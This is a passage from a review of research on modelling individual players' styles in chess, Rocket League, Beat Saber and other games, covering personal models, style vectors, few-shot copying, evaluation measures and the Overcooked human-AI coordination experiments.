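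Search also made Allie better at predicting players rated 2300 and above, while it had made Maia worse at predicting weaker players. Strong players calculate more accurately, so a model that doesn't search may miss moves they find.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues made preliminary attempts to model individual grandmasters, but did not get the same gains as for ordinary players. They suggest that the strongest players often choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary chess engines already predict well. That would leave less room for a model based on typical human play to improve. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3's advantage over earlier models grows with rating, so it may be a better starting point for modeling grandmasters. However, this advantage in predicting strong players in general doesn't show that a model can tell one grandmaster's choices from another's.

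### Rehearsing against a particular opponent

Chess players already study their opponents' past games before a tournament. With a personal model, they could also practise against a copy of the opponent. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses this use of what it calls a mimetic model, which is trained on a specific person's data to predict and simulate that person's behaviour in new situations. A player could play hundreds of games against the model, take back moves to try alternatives, or let a superhuman chess program look for weaknesses.

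Their main worry about competition is that only one of the two players might have such a model. They also ask whether the person copied should have to consent, even when all the training games are public. The Transfer Maia paper shares the concern about competition, noting that its models could help people practise against a specific player and so improve their chances of winning.

This concern assumes that rehearsing against a copy of an opponent works. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues call it "still an open empirical question" whether such rehearsal has meaningful advantages over traditional training. The papers on Maia, Transfer Maia and Allie don't test this. Allie gave human opponents at many levels an even game, but nobody in that study practised against a copy of one person and then played the original.

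The personal models may offer some benefit, because they predict their players' blunders better than Maia does and can generalise from thousands of games that no opponent would have time to study. They could also help in the middlegame, where exact positions seldom recur and looking up old games rarely helps.

However, the model also has to extrapolate most there. If a chess program tries thousands of lines against the clone and keeps the ones that win, it will find the clone's weaknesses whether or not the real player shares them. Some will be errors in the model, and others may be real habits that the player drops after losing once because of them, as the monkeys dropped their preference for one side.

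Transfer Maia also has no input for the opponent. If a player takes more risks against weaker opponents, the model can learn only a mixture of cautious and risky play, except where the position or recent moves hint at who the opponent is. Researchers could check how much this matters by training a personal model on a player's existing games against lower-rated opponents and testing it on games against higher-rated ones.

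Testing whether rehearsal helps would require new games. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to practise against a copy of their next opponent, practise against a general model with the same rating, or study the opponent's past games for the same amount of time. They would then compare how often each group beat the real person. If rehearsal raised the win rate from 50% to 55%, each group would need roughly 1,600 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for a tournament but feasible on an online server, where Allie's researchers collected more than 7,000 games in a few weeks.

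## Chess and Rocket League: one shared model with a style vector for each player

Training a separate model for each player is feasible for 400 people but not for everyone on a chess server. Giving each of 47,864 players a separate copy of the base model that Omi and colleagues use would mean storing about 750 billion numbers. They instead train one shared model and store only 256 numbers for each chess player. They also apply the method to Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football in an enclosed arena.

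### From a style vector to a move

The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train a base model on everyone's games together, then freeze it. It learns how people play in general and has no input for who is playing.
2. They add a shared stock of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to some of the base model's layers. They train the adapters together with a style vector for each player, which sets how much of each adapter that player's copy uses.
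3. To add a new player later, they freeze the adapters as well and learn only a new style vector.

A layer in a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. An adapter adds a correction to this matrix:

h = (W₀ + ABᵀ)x.

A and B are narrow matrices, so the correction has few weights. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ has 65,536 weights. With 16 columns each, as in these models, A and B would have 8,192 in total. Such a correction is called low-rank because it can change the layer's output in only a few independent directions.

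If z is a player's style vector, the player's own A and B are weighted averages of those in the stock:

A = Σᵢ αᵢAᵢ and B = Σᵢ αᵢBᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The weights αᵢ are always positive and add up to 1.

Suppose there are two adapters and every matrix is a single number. The input x measures how exposed the enemy king is, and the output h raises the score of attacking moves. The base weight W₀ is 3. The first adapter has A = 2 and B = 1, and the second has A = 1 and B = −1. Two players, Anna and Ben, then get different layers:

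| | Style vector | Adapter weights | A | B | Correction AB | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2.2, 0) | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 4.52 |
| Ben | (0, 1.4) | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.72 | 2.28 |

When the enemy king is exposed, Anna's copy will favour attacking moves more strongly than Ben's, although both copies use the same base model and adapters.

The chess model has 32 adapters. It cuts each adapter into 8 slices and mixes every slice separately, so a style vector has 32 × 8 = 256 numbers. The same vector controls all 24 layers that have adapters. The Rocket League model has 16 adapters with 64 slices each, so its style vectors have 1,024 numbers.

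In chess, the adapters are in the layers that turn the base model's feature detectors up or down. A style vector can therefore strengthen or weaken the model's response to patterns it already detects. The model may be less able to copy a player who relies on a pattern that the base model never learned.

### Accuracy and cost

| | Chess | Rocket League |
|---|---|---|
| Players with a style vector | 47,864 | 2,000 |
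| Accuracy of the base model | 54.4% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy with style vectors | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Range across players | 45–69% | 44–72% |
| Players identified from 100 games | 94.4% | 86.7% |

To identify an unknown player, Omi and colleagues fit a new style vector to 100 of the player's games and found the stored vector that pointed in the most similar direction. They tested this on 10,000 of the chess players and 1,000 of the Rocket League players. With adapters trained on only 400 chess players, the method also picked the right person out of 10,000 others whose games weren't used in that training 87.6% of the time.

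Training the chess adapters and vectors took about 12 seconds per player on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 minutes for a separate model. The shared model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the separate models', so there is little reason to train a separate model for each player when copying large numbers of them.

The Rocket League accuracy is harder to interpret. The model predicts eight controls ten times a second, including steering, throttle, jump and boost, and a prediction counts as correct only if all eight match. There are 1,944 possible combinations, so random guessing would be right about 0.05% of the time. Players often hold the same controls for several tenths of a second, so a rule that repeated the last action might do far better than guessing. Omi and colleagues don't compare their model with such a rule. In the reversal task described earlier,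 a repetition rule predicted choices well but failed completely when it had to make the choices itself.

The replays also lack the three controls, out of eight, that rotate a car in the air. The researchers estimated these from the cars' movements, so for these controls the model is predicting an estimate of what the player did.

They mention running the model in the game, where it could not find its way around the arena until they removed repeated frames from the recordings and put the rest on a regular time step. But they report no measurements of whether a copy playing by itself drives like the player it imitates. A five-minute game contains about 3,000 decisions at this rate, so errors have many chances to compound.

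### Averaging, interpolating and steering players

Every player's style vector has the same format, so researchers can do arithmetic with the vectors. Omi and colleagues first tested averaging by merging two players' games and training a style vector on the merged set. In both chess and Rocket League, this vector was very similar to the average of the two players' own vectors. In chess, the moves of one such averaged player also fell between those of the two original players on measures such as king safety.

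A player who scores halfway between two others on every measure may not have a coherent style. A model trained on merged games learns a mixture, like the pooled model of the two penalty takers. Average scores can't distinguish a player who attacks moderately from one who attacks like Anna in one position and defends like Ben in the next.

The researchers next moved gradually from a weaker player's vector u to a stronger player's vector v:

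z = (1 − λ)u + λv, with λ going from 0 to 1.

They did this for 100 pairs of chess players, and at each step the new player played 1,000 simulated games against the stronger one. The new player's win rate rose roughly linearly to about half, as it should when both sides have the same vector. A coach could use this to create a practice opponent slightly stronger than a student. However, win rate measures only strength, so we don't know whether the players in between make the same kinds of mistakes as real players of that level.

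The third use is steering, which pushes a player towards a chosen trait. The researchers run the players' copies on a fixed set of positions and score the chosen moves with hand-written formulas from Stockfish, for example for how well a player uses a pair of bishops. They then take the players with unusually high scores and compute

Δ = (average vector of these players) − (average vector of all players).

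Adding Δ to any player's vector should strengthen the trait. If Δ were (1, −0.4) for attacking play, Ben's vector would change from (0, 1.4) to (1, 1). Each adapter would then have a weight of 0.5, and the total weight in the example would rise from 2.28 to 3.

Omi and colleagues adjusted the style vectors of 2,000 randomly chosen players to increase bishop-pair use and, separately, king danger. The intended trait increased each time, and the others changed modestly. But they used the same kind of simulation to select players and to check the result. It would be useful to know whether high-scoring players also show the trait in their own games. A label like "king danger" also may not match how players see themselves. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cautions that features computed from behaviour can predict how well someone fits a designer's category without predicting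 the style they attribute to themselves.

All the simulated games were chess, because running Rocket League games would have taken too many resources. No person played against an averaged, interpolated or steered opponent. The same model played both sides, which could hide its weaknesses. If it misplayed a certain endgame for every player it imitated, neither side would exploit the mistake, but a human opponent might.

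### Strength and openings

A style vector is whatever list of numbers best predicts a player's moves, so it will include anything that stays the same across the player's recordings, even things we wouldn't call style.

The chess vectors most clearly contain information about strength, because interpolating between a weak player's vector and a strong player's changed the win rate. Similarly, *How good was my shot?* (2026) describes a table tennis model whose learned player vectors encode skill level as well as style.

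Omi and colleagues describe no rating input to their base model, so some of the improvement from 54.4% to 59.0% may come from telling strong players from weak ones. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds a vector of 32 numbers for each player to Maia-3, which already receives both players' ratings. Among players rated 2500 and above, the personal vector reduced the average negative log-likelihood by only 0.41% and hardly changed move-matching accuracy. The reduction was 1.10% among players rated 1000 to 2500, and largest for the weakest players, who choose from a wider range of moves.

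These figures suggest that identifying the player improves a good model less when it already has the player's rating and the recent positions. But they aren't directly comparable with those of Omi and colleagues, because the players, the measure and the size of the vectors all differ. The separate models for 400 players also beat the Maia network nearest in rating by 4 to 5 percentage points, so a rating doesn't fully describe how an individual plays.

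Giving the base model the rating also keeps most of the information about strength out of the vector. When Carlson predicted players' ratings from their vectors, the predictions explained only 12% of the variation among club players and 16% among those rated 2500 and above. The figure rose to 48% when new players' vectors started from the average for their rating band.

The vector can include strength when the goal is only to copy a player, because a copy should be as strong as the original. This becomes a problem when a researcher wants to change a player's style without changing their strength, or the reverse. If people who use their bishops well are also stronger players, steering someone towards bishop-pair use may make them stronger too. Omi and colleagues don't report whether the steered players' strength changed.

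Chess players are also recognisable in large part by their openings. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, a simple method that used only each player's first five moves identified 93% of 2,844 players from 100 games, and 99% of the 400 players with separate models. A neural network given only the moves from the fifteenth onwards still identified 85% of the 2,844, and 92.5% of 522 players rated between 1900 and 2000. So players also differ in ways that neither their strength nor their memorised openings explain.

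Even so, a player's style vector can depend heavily on the opening. When the researchers split individual players' games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the average vectors of the two groups were as far apart as those of different players.

Carlson found that the benefit of the personal vector was also concentrated in the opening, at 1.35% in the first ten plies and much less afterwards. It was largest for castling and quiet pawn moves, and disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left. A personal vector might therefore help very little when an opponent plays something unusual on the second move.

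Researchers could test this with existing recordings by fitting a style vector to the games a player began with the king's pawn, then using it to predict the games the same player began with the queen's pawn. If the vector mainly stores opening choices, it should lose most of its advantage over a vector for the average player at the player's rating.

### Usual opponents, equipment and cheating programs

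A style vector may also reflect whom a player usually meets. Omi and colleagues randomly split individual players' games into 50 parts for chess and 20 for Rocket League, then fitted a vector to each part. Vectors from the same player were much more alike than vectors from different players. But each part contained a similar mix of opponents, so a habit that appears only against certain opponents would affect all of a player's vectors. These vectors would be consistent with each other but still misrepresent how the player acts against a new kind of opponent.

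Omi and colleagues acknowledge that style may depend on the opponent, the opening and the stage of the game, and suggest learning separate vectors for different parts of a player's data. This resembles the penalty-shooter model, which had an input for the opponent. Like that model, it would cover only the kinds of opponents in the recordings.

Splitting the games at random also hides change over time, because each part contains both old and recent games. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that people in virtual reality became harder to identify as the delay between the training and test sessions grew.

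A player's body and equipment matter more when the recordings contain physical movements. According to *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023), height and arm length are enough to tell tens or even hundreds of VR users apart. *Lumine* (2025) notes that in games played with a mouse, the same hand movement can cause larger or smaller movements on screen, depending on the player's settings.

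In *PlayerEmbed*, Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to turn 20 seconds of keyboard and mouse inputs into a vector that identifies the player. The game was DDraceNetwork, in which players swing through obstacle courses with a grappling hook. From two minutes of play, the network identified 95.0% of the 1,000 players it was trained on. It also identified 87.9% of 1,000 new players, with all 2,000 as possible answers. The network can't play the game, so it is a stylometry tool, not a generative model.

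When the researchers plotted the average vectors of all 2,000 players, most formed one large cloud, but four groups of 20 to 30 players stood apart. They inspected the gameplay and found that each group matched one modification of the game program. Two groups used unusual settings that changed the recorded inputs. The other two appear to have used cheating software. In one, the inputs were faster and more precise than any human could manage, and in the other, the cursor snapped to positions as if a program were helping to aim.

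If someone trained a generative model on these recordings, a cheating player's style vector would describe the person and the software together. The copy might predict the player's next inputs very well but aim far too accurately to represent the same person playing without the cheat.

Chess recordings have the same problem. Chess engines' accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied 59% to 77% of the moves by players rated 2900 to 3000 before Carlson removed them, though they were rare at lower ratings. A vector fitted to one of these accounts might mostly describe a chess program.

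Researchers can keep some of these influences out of the style vector by recording them separately. *BEACON* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) recorded 28 people playing the shooting game Valorant, most of them in a laboratory with consistent hardware, and saved each player's mouse sensitivity and key bindings. A model could take these settings as inputs. To check that the model had separated the person from the equipment, researchers could record the same people on two setups, fit the vectors on one and test them on the other.

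### Sixteen grandmasters and a different measure of style

So far, the main evidence that a style vector captures how someone plays has been move-matching accuracy, but a copy can match more moves and still have a less realistic overall pattern of play. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) compared copies of 16 famous players on both move-matching and overall pattern of play. They call the players world champions, although half of them, including Viktor Korchnoi and Bent Larsen, never held the classical world title.

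They froze Maia-2 and learned a new vector for each player, starting from the vector the model uses for ratings above 2000. Unlike Omi and colleagues, they trained no adapters. The personal vectors raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. When they added a search that ran 100 simulations for each move and played the most visited move, accuracy fell to 26.3%.

#### Jensen-Shannon divergence

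The second measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often two players do each kind of thing. If the first player does thing i with probability pᵢ and the second with probability qᵢ, let mᵢ be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 if the two players do everything equally often and 1 if they never do the same thing.

For the penalty taker who shoots left 60% of the time and a clone that always shoots left, the average probabilities are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. The player's sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.15, and the clone's is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32. The divergence is the mean of these two sums, about 0.24.

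A second clone that shoots left at random 60% of the time has a divergence of 0, but it matches fewer of the player's kicks than the first. Accuracy and divergence can therefore rank two clones in opposite order.

Chess has too many positions to count how often each move occurs. Sogliuzzo and colleagues described each move by the board before and after it, which takes 2,304 numbers. A neural network compressed these to 128 numbers, and a second method plotted each move on a flat map. The researchers divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid and calculated the share of moves in each cell.

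Each copy then chose a move in every position from its player's held-out games, and the researchers compared the resulting grid with the grid for the player's training games. As a benchmark, they also compared the training grid with one built from the player's actual moves in the held-out games.

| | Moves matched, average | Divergence, average | Divergence, Anand | Divergence, Fischer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
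| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.174 |
| With a personal vector | 45.5% | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.176 |
| With a personal vector and search | 26.3% | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.140 |
| The player's own held-out games | – | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.069 |

#### How close the copies came

With search, the copies came closer to the players, but their average divergence of 0.101 was still more than twice the 0.046 for the players' own held-out games. It also equals the divergence between the two most similar players in the study, so by this measure the average copy is about as close to its original as those two grandmasters are to each other.

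The averages hide large differences between players. For Viswanathan Anand, the personal vector accounted for nearly all of the reduction in divergence. Adding search lowered the divergence by only 0.001 and reduced the share of matched moves from 46.4% to 26.7%. For Bobby Fischer, the personal vector slightly increased the divergence, which was still 0.140 with search, about twice the figure for his own held-out games.

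Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search may lead to moves that resemble the player's even when they don't match exactly. But they warn that smoothing may explain part of the improvement. Search can spread the copy's moves over more of the map, and compressing all of chess into 225 cells puts many different moves in the same cell. Both effects could lower the divergence without making the copy more like a particular person.

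Two checks would help. One is to run the search with ordinary Maia-2, without a personal vector. If the divergence falls by as much as it does with one, search is not bringing out anything personal. The other is to compare each copy with the other 15 players. If the copy of Mikhail Tal also moved closer to Anatoly Karpov's games, it would have become more like grandmasters in general.

Another partial explanation for the result may be that the copies, without search, always play their most probable move, like the clone that always shoots left. Sampling from the same probabilities might lower the divergence without adding search, and would probably match more than 26.3% of moves.

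Search doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. Carlson gave a small network Stockfish's evaluations of 16 likely moves and trained it on human games to learn when strong players find the moves an engine recommends. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players rated above 3000. Allie's search, which also used predictions of human play, left accuracy almost unchanged. The large drop in accuracy for the copies of the 16 grandmasters therefore probably comes from how their search chose moves.

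The divergence also doesn't measure when a player does something. A penalty taker's clone could shoot left 60% of the time, as the player does, but on different occasions, and the divergence would still be 0. The chess version reduces this problem by including the board before each move, but its 225 cells separate positions only coarsely, and it ignores the order of the moves.

*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) defines a player's style as a probability distribution over whole games, which includes the order of moves. To compare a copy with the original player by this definition, researchers would have to let the copy play complete games and reach its own positions. The copy should play against the kind of people the original player faced, because different opponents could change the games even if the copy were perfect.

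## Copying a new player from a few recordings: Maia4All and Robo-Saber

A separate chess model for one person became worthwhile only at roughly 5,000 games. Playing that many takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of players on Lichess have done it. Laboratory volunteers produce far less data (about 200 trials each in the penalty shot study), and few laboratory animals play for as long as the monkeys did. Style vectors cut the requirement to 100 games, and two newer models need even less. Maia4All copies a chess player from 20 games, and Robo-Saber copies a virtual reality player from five clips of about a second each. Both use recordings of thousands of other people to learn how players differ.

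### Maia4All: starting from similar players

In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) built Maia4All from Maia-2, which has 11 vectors of 128 numbers, one for each rating band. They first chose the 100 players with the most games in each band as prototypes, 1,100 in all, and gave each a personal vector that started as a copy of the band's vector. They then trained these vectors and the network's shared weights together. This enriched model is trained to respond to much finer differences than those between 11 rating bands, so a new player's vector can steer it more precisely.

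To add a new player, a second network compares the player with the prototypes. Tang and colleagues trained it to recognise which prototype had made a given set of moves, from the board before and after each move. The new player's vector e starts as a weighted average of the most similar prototypes' vectors:

e = Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ,

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. If two prototypes have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their vectors begin with 2 and −1, the new vector begins with 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Training then refines the vector, with the shared weights frozen, to make the player's recorded moves as probable as possible. Recognising a similar player is easier than predicting moves, so a few games can provide a good starting point even if they are too few to learn a vector from scratch.

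The researchers tested this on 110 players who were not prototypes, ten from each rating band. They fitted each vector to the player's first 800 positions, or about 20 games, and tested it on the player's last 2,048 positions of 2023. Move-matching accuracy was 53.22%, compared with 51.46% for Maia-2, a gain of less than one matched move in a 40-move game. The typical probability given to the player's actual move rose from about 22% to 23%. Separate models, tested on different players, gained about as much from 5,000 games.

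The 110 players weren't newcomers. Tang and colleagues also tested the method with about 2,500 games from each of them, and held most of those games back for the 20-game test. Someone who has only ever played 20 games may be improving quickly or playing erratically, and would probably be harder to copy.

### The individual and the nearest prototype

Is the copy an individual, or just the most similar prototype under a new name? Tang and colleagues report versions of the model that leave out one step or another, all with 20 games:

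| Model | Starting vector | Refined on the player's games | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | Rating band | No | 51.46% |
| Maia-2 | Rating band | Yes | 51.89% |
| Enriched | Rating band | No | 50.08% |
| Enriched | Rating band | Yes | 52.49% |
| Enriched | Similar prototypes | No | 51.67% |
| Enriched | Similar prototypes | Yes | 53.22% |

The prototypes alone beat Maia-2 by only 0.21 percentage points, and refinement adds another 1.55, so most of the gain comes from fitting the player's own moves. The prototypes still help. After refinement, a vector that started from them is 0.73 points better than one that started from the rating band.

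But refinement can also fix problems that aren't specific to the individual. The enriched model does worse than Maia-2 when it uses the old rating vectors, probably because they no longer fit its changed shared weights. Refinement then recovers 2.41 points, but some of this gain may come from a correction that would help any player. Refining an average of prototypes could also include such a correction, since the model was never trained on that average.

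Researchers could separate the two effects by refining the vector on 20 games by someone else with the same rating and similar prototypes, then testing it on the original player. If accuracy stayed near 53.22%, little of the gain would be personal. Tang and colleagues don't report this test. Their matching network picks the right player out of 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time, so 20 games contain plenty of information about identity, but this doesn't show how much of the copy's accuracy is personal.

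Using 500 games instead of 20 raises accuracy surprisingly little, to 53.65%. Training the shared weights as well raises it to 53.95%, but doing so with only 20 games lowers it, presumably because the network fits accidental details of those games. A vector of 128 numbers may be too small to hold everything that can be learned about a player from 500 games, or much of what the model still gets wrong may be unpredictable.

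Starting from prototypes can also make predictions worse. Tang and colleagues tried the same method on a language model that imitates authors, using 100 well-represented authors as prototypes and 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each new author. Predictions improved for 22 of 30 authors and got worse for the other eight. One of the eight was the sociologist Franz Oppenheimer, whom the network matched with the novelists H. G. Wells and Upton Sinclair. A model of a chess player with an unusual style might likewise start from the wrong prototypes, and 20 games might not be enough to correct it.

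The method also needs many well-recorded prototypes, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A laboratory with three monkeys has far fewer than 1,100 prototypes, so it could not copy a fourth monkey this way unless many laboratories pooled recordings of the same game.

### Robo-Saber: copying movements from short clips

*Robo-Saber* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) copies how people move in Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which coloured blocks fly towards the player in time with music. The player holds a virtual sabre in each hand and must cut each block with the correct sabre in the correct direction, while avoiding bombs and walls. A "map" sets when and where the blocks, bombs and walls arrive during a song. The model generates the position and orientation of the headset and both hand controllers. After cleaning, its training data contain about 2.36 million recordings by 71,070 players.

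Each reference clip records both the player's movements and the objects they faced, so the model can learn how the player responds to particular arrangements of blocks. A neural network called the style encoder turns the clips into a vector, so Robo-Saber doesn't have to train a vector for each new player, as Maia4All does.

The model then repeats four steps:

1. A second network, the game encoder, takes the style vector, the latest pose and the objects due in the next two seconds. It gives probabilities for discrete codes that stand for patterns of movement.
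2. The model samples several codes, and a decoder turns each one into about a second of movement.
3. A simplified simulator of the game, TorchSaber, scores each of these candidates.
4. The model performs the candidate with the highest score and continues from the pose in which it ends.

The codes come from a network that learns to compress and reconstruct real movements. The game encoder learns to predict the code for the player's actual movement, and training reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the encoder's code probabilities and those computed from that movement. Separate codes can represent different ways of cutting the same blocks, much as separate bell curves represented the monkeys' different paths.

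#### Scores on new maps

Robo-Saber's play is a free-running simulation that can last for minutes. Kim and colleagues tested it on 7,107 players and 8,465 maps held out of training. They compared the copy's score with the real player's score for 66,397 player-map pairs. With five clips, the correlation was 0.789. This comes close to an intervention test, because a new map changes the situation and the recordings show how well the real player did on it.

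Part of the correlation must come from the maps, since a hard map lowers almost everyone's score. Robo-Saber can capture this without any information about the player. But the correlation rose as the model received more clips, so the clips do contain some information about skill. Comparing players only with others on the same map would show how much.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the copies are too good, because it would be unchanged if every copy scored 0.1 higher than its original. We have reason to expect this error because the model always performs its best candidate. If a novice would hit a difficult block half the time, and each of 32 candidates independently has the same chance, at least one candidate will almost certainly hit it. Kim and colleagues report that the copies' scores were generally closer to the real ones when the model had clips, so the clips limit the problem.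 But choosing the best candidate still makes a player's mistakes harder to copy.

The generated movements also don't have to obey the limits of a human body. When Kim and colleagues made a physically simulated body follow them, it did reasonably well on the Normal and Hard levels but could not keep up with people on the two hardest. They attribute this shortfall mainly to the program that controls the body, so it doesn't prove that a person couldn't make the same movements.

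The number of clips matters because one clip may be unrepresentative. When the researchers used clips from the top 5% of players, the model scored lower with one clip than with none. They suggest that a random clip may show the player standing idle. With five clips, the model scored slightly above the 60th percentile of human players.

#### Recognising the copied player

Two players can get the same score with very different movements, so Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise the held-out players from their real recordings. They then gave it six segments of generated play and checked whether the copied player was among its top k predictions. The classifier recognised the player significantly more often when Robo-Saber had clips to work from, and more often with five clips than with one.

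This is a better test than having the model score its own output, because the classifier was trained only on real play. Real players are also easy to recognise from their movements. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* reports that a different system picked the right Beat Saber player out of more than 50,000 in 73.20% of cases from ten seconds of movement, and in 94.33% from 100 seconds. A perfect copy should be as recognisable as new recordings of the original player, so Robo-Saber's score should be compared with how often its own classifier recognises the real players from segments of the same length.

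The classifier may still recognise players by their bodies rather than by how they play. The researchers shifted everyone's recordings to a standard height, but the distance between head and hands can still reveal long arms. A copy that reproduced this distance could be recognised as the original player even if it cut the blocks quite differently. Researchers could check this by having the classifier compare people with similar proportions.

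### Matching averages without human recordings

Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, do without human recordings altogether. They train agents to reach chosen averages, such as how aggressive or mobile a player is. In their game, two teams of two move around a grid to collect coins, take diamonds guarded by deadly computer characters, and attack each other. Six numbers describe a player's behaviour:

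- the share of the player's score that comes from coins
- the share from diamonds
- the share from kills
- the total score, relative to a maximum
- the average distance from the teammate
- the share of the map visited

Each agent receives a random target b* for these numbers at the start of a game. If bₜ is the agent's record so far, its reward for each step is

rₜ = λ( ‖bₜ₋₁ − b*‖ − ‖bₜ − b*‖ ) / ‖b*‖,

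where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The agent earns a reward for getting closer to the target and loses it for moving away. With λ = 10 and a target of length 1, an action that reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 earns 1 point. After practice equivalent to 5,500 hours of play, a single network could aim for any target without further training.

To imitate a real player, a developer would enter that player's averages as the target. Cilan and Özgövde leave testing this with people to a future study. In games between agents, the shares of the score were close to their targets. The distance from the teammate was the hardest to control because the teammate had a different target. Agents also moved around more than their targets required.

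Even a perfect match on all six numbers would be a weaker result than predicting a player's decisions. Two players might each get 40% of their points from kills, but one attacks only when in good health and the other only when a teammate is near. Their averages can be identical even though an opponent should play differently against each.

The reward can also produce decisions that no person would make. An agent that has got too many of its points from kills is rewarded for sparing a defenceless opponent and picking up coins, because this brings that share back down. The problem gets worse when the opponents change. A real player who gets 40% of their points from kills against weak opponents might manage only 10% against strong ones, but the agent would still be rewarded for approaching 40%. The reward treats a result of the old games as the player's goal, which is the mistake Lucas warned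 about.

The method is better suited to inventing players than to copying real ones. A developer could use it to check whether a new map puts cautious players at a disadvantage, even before anyone has played the game.

### Adding an opponent

Robo-Saber learns from people's actual movements, but it copies style without strategy, because Beat Saber has no opponent. The blocks arrive on schedule whatever the player does, so a bad swing can leave the copy in an awkward pose but can't change which blocks come next. In a game like virtual fencing, one bad swing could change what the opponent does next and lead to situations the real player would never have faced.

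Chess has an opponent, but Maia4All's main test is predicting the player's next move, so the opponent never reacts to the copy. The model also doesn't take the opponent's strength into account. So with either model, a copy made from a few recordings has not been shown to adapt to an opponent as the original player would.

A two-player version of Robo-Saber would have to pass an intervention test, in which the opponent's behavior is changed. Suppose two fencers of equal skill each guard their left side half the time against ordinary opponents. They then face someone who mostly attacks that side. One fencer soon guards it 80% of the time, and the other only 60%. Copies made from clips recorded before the change should show the same difference when they face the new opponent. If both copies went to 70%, the model would have learned how people adapt on average but not how these two fencers do.

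Choosing the best candidate would become harder too. TorchSaber can score a swing because the position of every block is known in advance. A fencing simulator would need a second behaviour model to predict how the opponent would react to each possible swing. If this model were accurate and the copy always chose the best reply, the copy might beat opponents who would have fooled the original player.

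The clips would probably have to change. Five separate seconds of play can show how someone holds a sabre or how fast they swing, but not how many times an opponent must repeat an attack before the player starts to expect it. Researchers would need to record several consecutive bouts against the same opponent and give the model clips from the beginning and the end.

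## Overcooked and Diplomacy: agents trained with human models and then tested with real people

Researchers have also tested clones with partners and opponents who react in two other games, the cooking game Overcooked and the board game Diplomacy. They trained a program, usually called an agent, to score as highly as possible with a clone of human players, then had it play with real people. These experiments test the clone indirectly, because an agent that relies on something only the clone does should score worse with people. The clones represent human players in general, not particular individuals.

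### One clone for training and another for testing

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

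The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games of about 1,200 steps for each kitchen. They divided each kitchen's games at random into two sets and fitted a clone to each set by behavioural cloning. They trained the agent with one clone and tested it with the other, called the human proxy, in place of a person. An agent tested only with its training partner could score well by exploiting accidental details of that clone.

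The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to higher scores more likely. In most kitchens, agents that trained only with a clone never learned to play well, because they could let the clone earn the points. The researchers therefore started with self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. For comparison, they trained one agent entirely by self-play and another in a population of three agents that played with each other.

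Both comparison agents scored very well with their usual partners and much worse with the human proxy. The clone-trained agent did better with the proxy than either of them. An agent trained with the proxy itself did better still, so the clone-trained agent lost some points because the two clones differed.

Those differences mattered far more for a planning program tested in two of the kitchens. It computed a nearly perfect response to the training clone, but when paired with the proxy it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The loops were hard to escape because every player in this test always took its most probable action.

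### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played with only one of the three agents, in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than either comparison agent, but its advantage depended on the kitchen:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Score of the clones when paired with themselves | Clone-trained agent with people |
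|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily get in each other's way | Mostly similar to average people | Beat the comparison agents, and pairs of people |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they go round the same way | Mostly similar to average people | Beat the comparison agents, and pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | Mostly similar to average people | Beat both from one starting position, did less well from the other |
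| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | Much lower | About level with the better comparison agent |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round it | Much lower | About level with the better comparison agent |

So the agent was most helpful where the clone played most like a competent person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the poor clones in the last two kitchens gave the agent wrong expectations about its partner.

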